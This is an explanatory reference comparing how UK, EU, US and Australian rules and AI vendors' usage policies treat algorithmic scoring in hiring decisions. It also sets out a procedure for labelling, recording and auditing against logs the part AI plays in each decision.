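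In the UK and California, human involvement before a decision can exempt it from the rules, whereas in Colorado, human review is a remedy after an adverse outcome. The employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it is unclear how much this limits the duty. If 10% of 350 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the total would be just under six hours, and the employer would struggle to argue that this was unreasonable.

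The employer must also disclose the tool before using it in a decision, although a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The provider must tell the employer the tool's intended uses and known limitations. In discrimination cases, the provider is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the provider intended, marketed, configured or otherwise provided for. A provider in Workday's position would therefore have to explain why its product offered a setting for rejecting low scores.

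These duties are lighter than those in the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which this act replaces. The legislature dropped the requirements for impact assessments, risk management policies and reports to the attorney general about discrimination risks, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins.

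Australia's test covers a computer program that makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. It applies only if the program uses personal information and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The program doesn't have to use AI, so a simple cut-off in an old personnel system can count.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe such decisions in their privacy policies. They must list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved, and distinguish decisions that a program makes alone from those it contributes to. The new rule doesn't give the applicant a right to a human review or an explanation of his own rejection. He can only look up the general description in the privacy policy.

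US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect, for example on someone's access to employment. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of "high-impact", because a minor input to a serious decision doesn't qualify. If an agency gave an AI-generated score the same weight as four other items on an assessment form, the score could influence many outcomes without being a principal basis for any of them.

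Under the memorandum, an AI system can be classified as high-impact with or without human oversight. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and offer people a way to appeal. Private employers have no duties under the memorandum.

### What is the system intended for?

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In employment, they include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A tool sold for scoring applicants is therefore high-risk even before an employer uses it.

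Human involvement has "no effect on the classification" of an AI system as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The classification depends on what the tool is for, and a recruiter's ability to override its score doesn't change that. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is high-risk.

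One of the draft's examples is a tool that scores and ranks candidates or labels them "high fit" or "low fit". Recruiters can review, override or supplement its recommendations, but the tool is still high-risk because they use its output as a primary input. Another is a background-checking tool that marks applicants as low, medium or high risk. The employer formally requires a human review, but in practice may move applicants marked high risk down the list or exclude them before anyone opens their files.

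Article 6(3) exempts some systems that fall under a listed use but don't pose a significant risk, including because they don't materially influence the outcome. A system qualifies if it does one of four things:

- *It performs a narrow procedural task.* A tool may check an applicant's professional licence against an official register, or propose interview times that suit both sides.
- *It improves the result of a completed human activity.* A tool may flag contradictions in a finished assessment, but it can't supply a substantially different verdict.
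- *It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.* An employer may audit anonymised records of earlier hiring rounds for bias. The tool must not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
- *It prepares for an assessment.* A tool may find the legal provisions and internal guidelines that an official needs, but it can't evaluate the case in front of her.

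None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their performance at work. The applicant-scoring tool profiles people, so its provider couldn't exempt it by calling the score "preparatory". The Commission also excludes scores and rankings from the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

Small changes to a product can determine whether it is high-risk. In the Commission's view, a tool that writes a job advertisement from qualifications set by a recruiter is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk because it helps to determine who can get the job. The classification also depends on who uses the tool. Software that a job seeker uses to rank vacancies isn't high-risk, but software that an employment agency uses to rank candidates for its vacancies is.

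A provider can't gain an exemption by dividing its product into modules. If a module that reads CVs feeds a scoring model and together they influence the decision, the Commission assesses them as one system. It applies the same principle to AI agents. An agent that only arranges interviews can be exempt, but one that also chooses whom to invite can't qualify on the basis of its scheduling work.

Human involvement can still help a provider qualify for an exemption, but only if it shows that the system's task is limited. For instance, if a recruiter finishes her assessment before the software checks it for contradictions, this supports the claim that the software only improves completed work. Adding a confirm button to the scoring tool wouldn't support that claim.

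The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can overrule the provider's decision and can fine the provider for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules.

All these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that systems already in service by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although different provisions apply to public authorities. An employer could therefore keep using an older scoring tool outside these rules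 for years, while a competitor's new tool would have to comply from the start.

### One scoring tool under seven rules

The table compares two recruiters who use the same tool. One reads every file with the score beside it, and has the training, time and authority to disagree with it. The other reads only the files of high-scoring applicants and rejects everyone else. The last two columns show whether each rule applies to the rejections or, for M-25-21 and the AI Act, how it classifies the tool.

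| Rule | What it depends on | Reads every file | Rejects low scores unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision is solely automated | No, unless the score in effect settles the outcome | Yes |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Meaningful human involvement in the decision | No | Yes |
| California privacy regulations | Human involvement that meets three requirements | No | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Material influence on the decision | Yes, if the score affects the outcome | Yes |
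| Australia's Privacy Act | A program's substantial and direct part in the decision | Probably | Yes |
| M-25-21, if the employer is a federal agency | Output as a principal basis | High-impact only if the score carries enough weight | High-impact |
| EU AI Act | The provider's intended purpose | High-risk | High-risk |

Every rule in the table applies when a recruiter rejects applicants without reading their files. If she reads every file and uses her own judgement, the UK and Californian rules don't apply, because they are meant for decisions made without human judgement. Colorado's rule still applies, because the score also influences her decision. The AI Act also applies, because the provider has to classify the tool before selling it, and her later review doesn't change that classification.

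An employer in Germany that scores job applicants with AI would have to consider both the GDPR and the AI Act. If its recruiter reads every file and doesn't draw strongly on the score, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to her decisions, and the employer could truthfully say that it doesn't make automated decisions under that law. From December 2027, a new scoring tool would still be high-risk under the AI Act, and the employer would have duties as its deployer.

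A rule about solely automated decisions might also cover a workflow that Colorado's influence test leaves out, even though the rule sounds narrower. Suppose the tool summarises each CV without scoring it, and the recruiter reads the summaries instead of the CVs. Colorado's exemption for summaries would probably apply. In California, she might fail the second requirement for human involvement because she hasn't looked at the other relevant information. The UK's ICO could reach a similar conclusion.

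An AI summary of a CV is a borderline case under the AI Act. Converting CVs into a standard format can be exempt, but labelling information as "useful" or "less useful" for the assessment can't. Leaving six years of night shifts out of a summary in effect treats them as less useful, even though no label is shown.

### Which texts are final

The AI Act is law, but the guidelines on its high-risk category, published on 19 May 2026, are still a draft. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* (2026). On the last day, sixteen arbitration institutions warned that the draft could impose duties on the wrong organisations, so some passages may change. The final version has no formal timetable, but the plan is to agree on the text before the high-risk rules take effect, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on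 how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026).

Even the final guidelines won't be binding. The European Commission notes that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The examples give providers good evidence of how the Commission reads the law, but a court could disagree.

In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D are in force, but the guidance on them is still a draft. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, Edwin Coe expected a final version before the end of 2026, but in November the ICO's successor still called it forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which is due to follow.

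Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act on 14 May 2026. It requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what employers must tell people after an adverse outcome and on people's rights to correction and human review. The attorney general may also adopt rules on the meaning of "materially influence". These could include presumptions and examples, which would help with the case of the recruiter who sees every score but claims to ignore them. In May, Mayer Brown described all of these rules as still to come. The statute leaves much of the detail to the rules, so an employer should check for the adopted text before settling the wording of its notices.

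### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Companies that build products on another company's AI model must also follow that company's usage policy. OpenAI's policy of 29 October 2025 prohibits the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, housing, education, credit, insurance, medicine and essential government services.

Anthropic's usage policy, in effect since 15 September 2025, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring tools and CV screening. A qualified professional must review the output before a decision is finalised, and the organisation must disclose that it uses AI. When Anthropic announced this version, it said the requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. It isn't clear whether they cover a scoring tool that one company sells to another and only recruiters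 see, even though applicants can lose interviews because of it.

The policies are stricter than UK law on human review. A UK employer's automatic rejections can be legal if there are safeguards, but if the employer's tool runs on an OpenAI model, they would still break OpenAI's policy because nobody reviewed them. The employer would need to have a person review each rejection or use a different model.

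The companies' policies are also vaguer. OpenAI requires "human review" without specifying what the reviewer must read, how long she should take or whether she must be able to change the outcome. Confirming 350 rejections with one click might satisfy the wording of OpenAI's policy, but it wouldn't satisfy the ICO. Anthropic also requires that the reviewer be qualified and that the review happen before the decision is final, but a qualified reviewer can still hurry, as the reporting on Cigna's doctors suggests.

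A usage policy is part of a contract, so OpenAI or Anthropic can suspend a customer that breaks it. A rejected applicant isn't a party to the contract and generally can't use it to demand an explanation or a review. The policies also cover only companies that use these models. An employer could switch to an open-weight model on its own servers and no longer be bound by the policies, but its duties under the GDPR or Colorado's act would stay the same. OpenAI and Anthropic can also change their policies far faster than a legislature can amend a statute, so a product team needs to check the version in force.

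Usage policies can also affect a company's legal position. Colorado exempts chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations if the chatbot is not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy prohibits people from using its output in them. A policy that permits such use after human review may not meet the second condition. A company that wants the exemption for its chatbot would be safer prohibiting this use completely in its own terms.

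Under the European Commission's draft, a provider can't rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples or product positioning promote them. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Taken literally, this could affect general chatbots whose providers allow hiring decisions as long as a person reviews them.

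The employer may also take on the provider's duties if it sets up a general-purpose system that isn't high-risk to score CVs, because this changes the system's intended purpose. Those duties are heavier than a deployer's, and a personnel department that only wrote a prompt is unlikely to have planned for them.

### Nominal reviewers and ordinary tools

A rule that applies only to solely automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, and they spend the least on one who barely reads the cases. Many employers in the ICO's recruitment study had reviewers in name only and no safeguards, apparently in good faith. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

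The UK and California have responded by defining what the human reviewer must do. This closes the loophole in the written rules, but a regulator still has to find out whether the reviewer did it, and a rejected applicant will rarely know enough to complain.

The narrow rule has advantages, though, because it gives employers a reason to pay people to read applications, since those decisions then fall outside the rules. It also doesn't cover the many tools that contribute a little to decisions people clearly make themselves.

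Under an influence test, an employer can't avoid the law by adding a nominal reviewer, because the score shaped the outcome whether or not she clicked to approve it. But almost any software can influence a decision. Colorado's legislature excluded 14 technologies by name, including calculators, spell-checkers and web hosting, as well as nine categories of decisions and activities. Ordinary spreadsheets are exempt if a person analyses them, but not if they use machine learning. An employer could rank applicants with a fixed formula in a spreadsheet and stay outside the act, then come under it by replacing the formula with a small machine-learning model that produces nearly the same ranking.

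An influence test also gives employers less reason to review applications carefully. If a score affected the outcome, a Colorado employer has to send the same notices whether its recruiter read every file or rejected low-scoring applicants without reading theirs. And if nearly every employer posts a notice about AI, the notices won't help applicants tell which employers read the files.

Legislators seem to have attached lighter duties to broader tests. Australia's test covers a wide range of software, but organisations only have to add information to their privacy policies. Colorado requires notices and a limited right to review. The GDPR's test is much narrower and comes with a near-prohibition, which the Dutch authority enforced against Uber. Colorado's 2024 act combined a broad test with heavy duties, and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. California also dropped its "key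 factor" test. Two states are a small sample, but they suggest companies can successfully resist heavy duties on every tool that influences a decision.

The EU AI Act is the main exception because it imposes heavy duties even on tools that may only advise. It keeps these duties manageable by applying them to a closed list of uses and giving most of the work to the provider, who can do it once for all customers. This works well for addressing faults in the model, such as lower scores for people who took a career break, but less well when a recruiter stops reading after 50 files, because the provider classified the tool long before she started using it.

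For a rejected applicant, an influence test is the better basis for a right to know about the score, because he has an interest in knowing about it even if a recruiter also read his CV. Whether a person considered his case is a better basis for deciding how strong a remedy he needs. An employer can prepare for both by telling every applicant what part the score plays and training its recruiters to meet Colorado's definition of meaningful human review. A recruiter who meets that definition would probably satisfy the UK and Californian rules too if she reads the file before the rejection goes out, though Colorado's act would let her wait until the applicant asks.

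## How a product team can name, record and check the AI's role

An employer can tell applicants what part a score played in a decision only if it knows. A product team therefore has to label each decision point, record the facts behind the label, and check later whether the label is still accurate.

### Labelling one decision point

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard or a legal test. The team picks one decision point, such as inviting or rejecting an applicant, and goes through these questions until it can answer yes:

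1. Does an outcome follow when no person judges the case? If so, it is an automated decision.
2. Does AI propose the outcome, and must a person say yes before it takes effect? If so, it is a human approval.
3. Must a person reach the decision themselves, with the output as one input? If so, it is an AI-assisted decision.

If the answer is no every time, the output is an AI suggestion.

The team checks for automation first because a workflow can have a confirm button and still produce outcomes that nobody considered, as when a recruiter confirms 350 rejections at once. Before launch, the team has to judge from the design whether the workflow will produce such outcomes. It will if it has a veto window or a timer that applies the proposed outcome. A "select all" box only makes them likely, so the team has to check the logs once recruiters start using the product.

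If an applicant never hears back because his file sat at the bottom of a ranking, the team should label that outcome too. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) quotes the new Australian privacy rules, under which making a decision includes "refusing or failing to make a decision".

The word "must" separates an AI-assisted decision from a suggestion, but a "suggestion" label can become outdated even if the product doesn't change. If the logs show that the recruiter opens an optional side panel before nine out of ten verdicts, the team should treat her decisions as AI-assisted.

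Some paths need several labels. If the employer automates invitations for the highest-scoring applicants, has the recruiter judge those in the middle and puts the lowest-scoring in an approval queue, the team should label the three groups separately. If a form has room for only one label, the safest choice is the most automated role that can lead to a rejection, which here is human approval.

### The role record

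A label is hard to check unless the team also writes down why it chose it. Suppose the employer sets up its scoring tool as an approval queue for all 400 applicants. A role record for that decision point could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to invite an applicant for shift manager to an interview |
| Who is affected | About 400 applicants per vacancy |
| AI output | A score from 0 to 100, with "invite" from 60 upwards and "do not invite" below |
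| What happens by default | No letter goes out. After five working days, the case moves to a second recruiter |
| Who can change the outcome, and on what evidence | Either recruiter, after reading the CV and the applicant's answers |
| How it is reversed | The applicant can ask for a review within 14 days. The employer can reopen the application until it fills the post |
| Accountable owner | Head of recruitment |
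| Role | Human approval |

The entry about the default is the most important, because it determines the answer to the procedure's first question. It also has to cover what happens when the wait ends. For example, "Waits for the recruiter" would be incomplete if the software closed every open application after 30 days.

Lawyers advising Australian companies recommend a similar inventory. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) lists the decision, the personal information used, the type of output, the extent of human intervention, the affected groups, the vendor and the accountable owner. The vendor is worth adding to the role record, since the employer may need the vendor's help to explain a score. But a team could describe the extent of human intervention as "high", which nobody can check, so it is better to name the person who can change the outcome and the documents she sees.

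The owner should be someone who answers for how the employer uses the tool. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a template public bodies use to publish details of their algorithms, recommends someone with operational accountability, not just responsibility for technical delivery. It also calls for a role title, which stays correct when the person leaves.

A provider can fill in only part of the record. It knows what the score means and which settings the product has, but the employer decides how many recruiters to assign and what they have to read. The provider could complete its part before giving the record to the employer, and include a warning beside each setting that would change the AI's role.

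### Testing the label against the logs

For each case, the software should log the score, the recommendation, the model version, which documents the recruiter opened and when, her verdict, and her reason if she disagreed. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, also expects organisations to log overrides and document how they test the system, including sample sizes and acceptable error rates. The team should set the error limits before it sees the results, because otherwise it may be tempted to accept them.

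Five measures help to test the label, and each leaves something out:

- *Share of cases opened.* If a file stayed closed, its applicant got an automated decision, unless the recruiter read it outside the software. An open file isn't proof that she read it.
- *Time per case.* Nobody can read a CV and six answers in four seconds. But ten minutes on the clock may mean that the recruiter went to get coffee.
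- *Override rate by score band.* This shows where she disagrees with the tool, but not whether she was right to.
- *Reversals on appeal.* These point to errors that her review missed. They leave out everyone who didn't appeal, so a low number may only mean that few applicants knew they could.
- *Errors caught in test cases.* These show how many planted errors she catches, but only of the kinds that the team thought to plant.

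Reasons for overrides are useful only if the team can sort them. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, advice for lenders from a credit-scoring company, recommends a code for each reason and warns against vague ones such as "general" or "miscellaneous". For example, "relevant experience missing from the score" would be more useful than "recruiter's judgement" because it would point the provider to a fault in the model.

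A manager can also ruin these measures by turning them into targets. If recruiters have to override at least 5% of recommendations, a busy recruiter can meet the target by overriding a few at random.

### When the average hides the problem

Suppose the employer's logs for one vacancy show the following (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Applicants | Files opened | Recommendations overridden | Override rate |
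|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 15 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 60–79 | 35 | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| 40–59 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 0–39 | 250 | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| All | 400 | 155 | 40 | 10% |

This recruiter overrode only one of the 250 recommendations for applicants who scored below 40. The overall override rate still looks healthy at 10%, the same as that of the recruiter in the earlier reliance example, who read all 100 of her files.

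The recruiter confirmed 245 rejections without opening the files. This is more worrying than the near-zero override rate, since the tool could be right about nearly all of these applicants. When she did open a file in this band, she overrode the recommendation in one case out of five, much as she did for scores between 40 and 59.

Five files are far too few for an estimate, and she may have had a reason to open those five, such as a colleague's tip. The employer could have her read 50 of the other 245, picked at random, which would take a little over eight hours at ten minutes each. If she would have invited five of those 50, the best estimate for all 245 is about 25 missed applicants, though the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 50. This check would show only where she would have disagreed with the tool, and someone else might disagree with her.

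If the recruiter had opened all 250 files and still overridden only one recommendation, the logs wouldn't show whether the tool was accurate or she was going along with low scores. The employer would need test cases to find out.

Teams also benefit from separating overrides by direction, as lenders do. According to FICO, a high-side override declines someone who scored above the cut-off, and a low-side override approves someone who scored below it. The recruiter made 17 high-side and 23 low-side overrides. A lender can check whether the borrowers it approved despite low scores repay their loans, and FICO suggests also approving a few high-side cases that staff would otherwise decline. An employer can similarly track the low scorers it hires, but it may take years to hire enough of them to learn much.

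The label in the role record is now wrong for 245 applicants, who received automated decisions. For the other 155, the logs are consistent with human approval. The employer can have a recruiter read the remaining files before any letters go out, which takes about 41 hours per vacancy, or it can keep the workflow, change the label and provide the safeguards for automated decisions. Removing the "select all" box wouldn't be enough, since the recruiter could still click through 245 names one by one without reading the files.

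### Carrying the label into the product

People who oversee AI need to know what their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which groups of three computer scientists or psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They described four needs, including a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. The study was small and didn't compare button labels, but it gives designers good reason to state on the screen what a click means.

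A button that rejects an applicant should be labeled with its consequence, such as "Reject this applicant and send the letter", rather than "Next". It should appear on the applicant's own page, below the CV. In an AI-assisted workflow, the recruiter could instead choose "invite" or "reject" in an empty field and press "record my decision". An automated workflow needs no confirm button, but it should show "rejected automatically at 18:00" with a link for reopening the case.

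The notice to the applicant should use the same label. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that explanations of automated decisions cover the system's role in the decision-making process. Lawyers writing in Legal 500 doubt that a blanket statement such as "We may use AI when delivering our services" will be enough in an Australian privacy policy.

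In the example, the employer needs two letters. One could read: "Our software recommended that we not invite you. A recruiter read your application and agreed." The other would have to read: "Our software rejected your application because of its score. No recruiter read it. You can ask for a review until 14 March." The software should choose the letter based on that applicant's log, because if it relied on the employer's written policy, everyone would get the first letter. An employer that is embarrassed to send the second letter may hire another recruiter.

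Marketing claims should describe only what the provider can know. For example, the provider can test the claim "The software sends no rejection until a user confirms it." Whether "Your recruiters make every decision" is true depends on what its customers do, and in this example it is false for 245 people. The EDPS says it is wrong to assume that a supervising human rules out automated decision-making.

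Instructions to customers can close some of this gap. Thomsons' *Opening the black box* advises Australian companies to ask their vendors what outputs a program generates, whether the customer can configure it, and how people review the outputs. A provider could answer these questions in advance, for instance with a note beside the bulk-confirm setting: "If you switch this on, your staff can reject applicants without opening their files. Check how often they do."

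### When to label again

A label describes a workflow at one time. The team should go through the questions again after any of these changes:

- *More cases or fewer reviewers.* If 1,200 people apply instead of 400, reading every file takes 200 hours instead of 67.
- *A new default.* Examples are a timer, a verdict field that already contains "reject", or a change from waiting to sending.
- *Automatic approval.* The employer lets the software handle a group of cases by itself, perhaps "only the very low scores".
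- *A new model, input or cut-off.* Recruiters may treat the new scores differently, and applicants may move from one group to another.
- *A new use.* A manager starts using the interview score to set starting pay.
- *A tool that staff brought in themselves.* Nobody labelled it because nobody bought it.
- *A log result outside the limits.* For example, recruiters opened fewer than 95% of files in one score band.

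Staff can give AI a new role in a decision by using an ordinary chatbot. According to Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026), Australia's privacy regulator considers that a business has arranged for a computer program to contribute to decisions if it merely lets employees draft performance assessments with an AI chat tool and those assessments determine promotions. The personnel department may not know this is happening, so the team has to ask managers how they write their assessments.

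An employer also needs to know when the provider changes the software. Legal 500 recommends contracts that require providers to report material changes to models, rules or AI features. Changes in the number of cases or recruiters are easier to overlook because they happen without a software release. The software could at least alert the owner when there are more open cases than the recruiters can read in a week.

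### What existing schemes record

Published schemes cover parts of this, but they serve different purposes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs the work. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent, and at level 3, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice and preferences. At level 4, the user is an approver, needed only when the agent gets stuck or before it takes a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

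The paper's most useful idea is that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple agent whose only tool is a calculator run all day. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's model, tools or environment changed, though a tripling of applications probably wouldn't count.

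The levels are less useful for labelling a single decision. An interview agent at level 4 might send invitations by itself but ask before sending a rejection, so one level covers both automated decisions and human approvals. A 48-hour veto window doesn't fit any level well, because the recruiter does more than observe but doesn't have to approve anything. The scale also describes only the role of the user, whoever gave the agent its task. The applicant isn't a user, so his chance to appeal doesn't affect the level.

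Reversibility is also missing. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels, treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises the action. For example, a recruiter's approval doesn't make a rejection letter easier to take back.

Feng and colleagues also suggest a test in which an evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent succeeds often enough. The evaluator infers the level from a log of that involvement. The test measures how much help the agent needs, although it resembles checking a label against logs. An unreliable agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and might get a lower level than its behaviour warrants.

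The same name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reprints a scale in which the *AI* is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. Feng and colleagues give these titles to the user, in the opposite order. A record that contains only "level 3" is therefore of little use. The older terms can also cause confusion. Kandikatla and Radeljić distinguish a human in command from a human in the loop, but in their clinical-trial examples of both, a researcher reviews the AI's proposal and confirms or changes it. Under the procedure above, both examples are human approvals.

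Canada's federal departments must assess risk before they automate administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, which places each project on one of four impact levels. The level determines what the department must do, including how much human involvement the project needs. Departments must also publish the results. The questionnaire covers matters the role record leaves out, such as data quality and consultation.

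Only one question, worth 8 of the 169 risk points, is about the decision itself, compared with 55 points for data and 52 for impact. Good answers about safeguards can also lower the level. A project with 88 risk points is at 52%, which is level III, but if it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the score drops by 15% to about 44%, which is level II. Departments that don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score, so a project can look safer because information is missing. Because the level applies to the whole project, it wouldn't show that a recruiter reads the files of 155 applicants and skips those of 245.

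The UK standard comes closest to a record of the AI's role. It has fields for how a tool fits into the decision process, what information it gives staff, what people decide and review, how often the organisation uses it, what training staff receive and how people can appeal. Anyone can read the published records.

The guidance illustrates these fields with a fictional council whose software proposes school places for about 3,000 children a year. Admissions staff "sense check" the allocations and can override them, and a director approves the result before families hear about it. The council counts overrides and successful appeals, but the example doesn't include how many of the 3,000 cases anyone looks at individually. If staff check 200 that look odd on a map, the other 2,800 are automated decisions under the procedure above, even though a director approved them all.

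Microsoft's 18 design guidelines for human–AI interaction, from 2019, include making clear what a system can do and making its output easy to dismiss or correct. Google's People + AI Guidebook advises teams to consider whether to automate a task or help people do it. Both can improve the recruiter's screen, but neither includes a form for recording who can change an applicant's outcome.

### Will teams choose the convenient label?

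A team that chooses its own label has a reason to avoid "automated decision", because that label can bring legal duties. In October 2025 the Australian privacy regulator, the OAIC, looked at the websites of 23 government agencies that may legally automate decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, four disclosed that they did, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. Some of the other 19 may not automate any decisions, even though they are allowed to.

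One agency in that review stated that it doesn't use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both can be true if the fee calculator contains no AI. Someone who pays a wrong fee has the same problem whether a neural network or a spreadsheet calculated it, which is a good reason to label the decision rather than the technology.

The procedure makes a convenient label harder to defend, because anyone with the logs can check the answer to the first question. A team can still cheat by not keeping logs or by counting a file as "opened" when the recruiter scrolls past it, so somebody outside the team should check a few cases in each score band. Legal 500 similarly recommends that companies relying on human oversight to stay outside the Australian rules regularly test whether reviewers examine the outputs "or simply approve".

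A false label may not help the company much, since regulators can look at what staff do. In May 2026 the OAIC consulted on how to tell whether a program contributes enough to a human decision to fall under the Australian rules. The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper submission questions* (2026) lists factors such as how far people rely on the output and how likely they are to override it. Corrs' *Automated decision making* describes one test case, in which an agency's chatbot summarises candidates and recommends who is eligible, but staff always make the final decision. The OAIC asked for views on such a system, particularly where staff consistently follow the recommendation.

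These steps mainly help employers that believe their own description of the AI's role but have never checked it by counting. They won't stop the smaller number that are determined to mislead.

### What the records cost

Recording every decision point in full would take a lot of time. According to the UK government, most teams need about three to five hours to write one of its transparency records once they have the information, and collecting it from suppliers and colleagues can take much longer. An early version of the Canadian questionnaire, with around 60 questions, took at least 35 minutes to complete, according to OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019). The current version has 106 questions.

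Suppose a company has 40 decision points in its software. Writing a full record for each, at four hours per record, would take 160 hours, or about a month of one person's work, and some of that time would probably go to minor decisions such as the order of items in a menu. If only six are high-impact, the company could write full records for those and spend five minutes on a one-line label for each of the others, which would take about 27 hours in total.

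A team should decide how much to record about a decision point by its effect on people, because autonomy alone is a poor guide. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues, calls for stricter controls at higher levels, and this makes sense for two agents doing the same work. But software that sends interview reminders without asking anyone is fully autonomous and nearly harmless, while a ranking that the recruiter is free to ignore can keep 40 people from getting an interview.

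It is still worth spending five minutes on each one-line label, because a harmless tool can be put to a new use where its errors matter. The UK guidance gives the example of software that turns images into text. A department that uses it to digitise an archive probably doesn't need to publish a record. If the department also uses it to read handwritten application forms, people whose handwriting it misreads could be refused a service. Somebody has to notice that the old label no longer fits.
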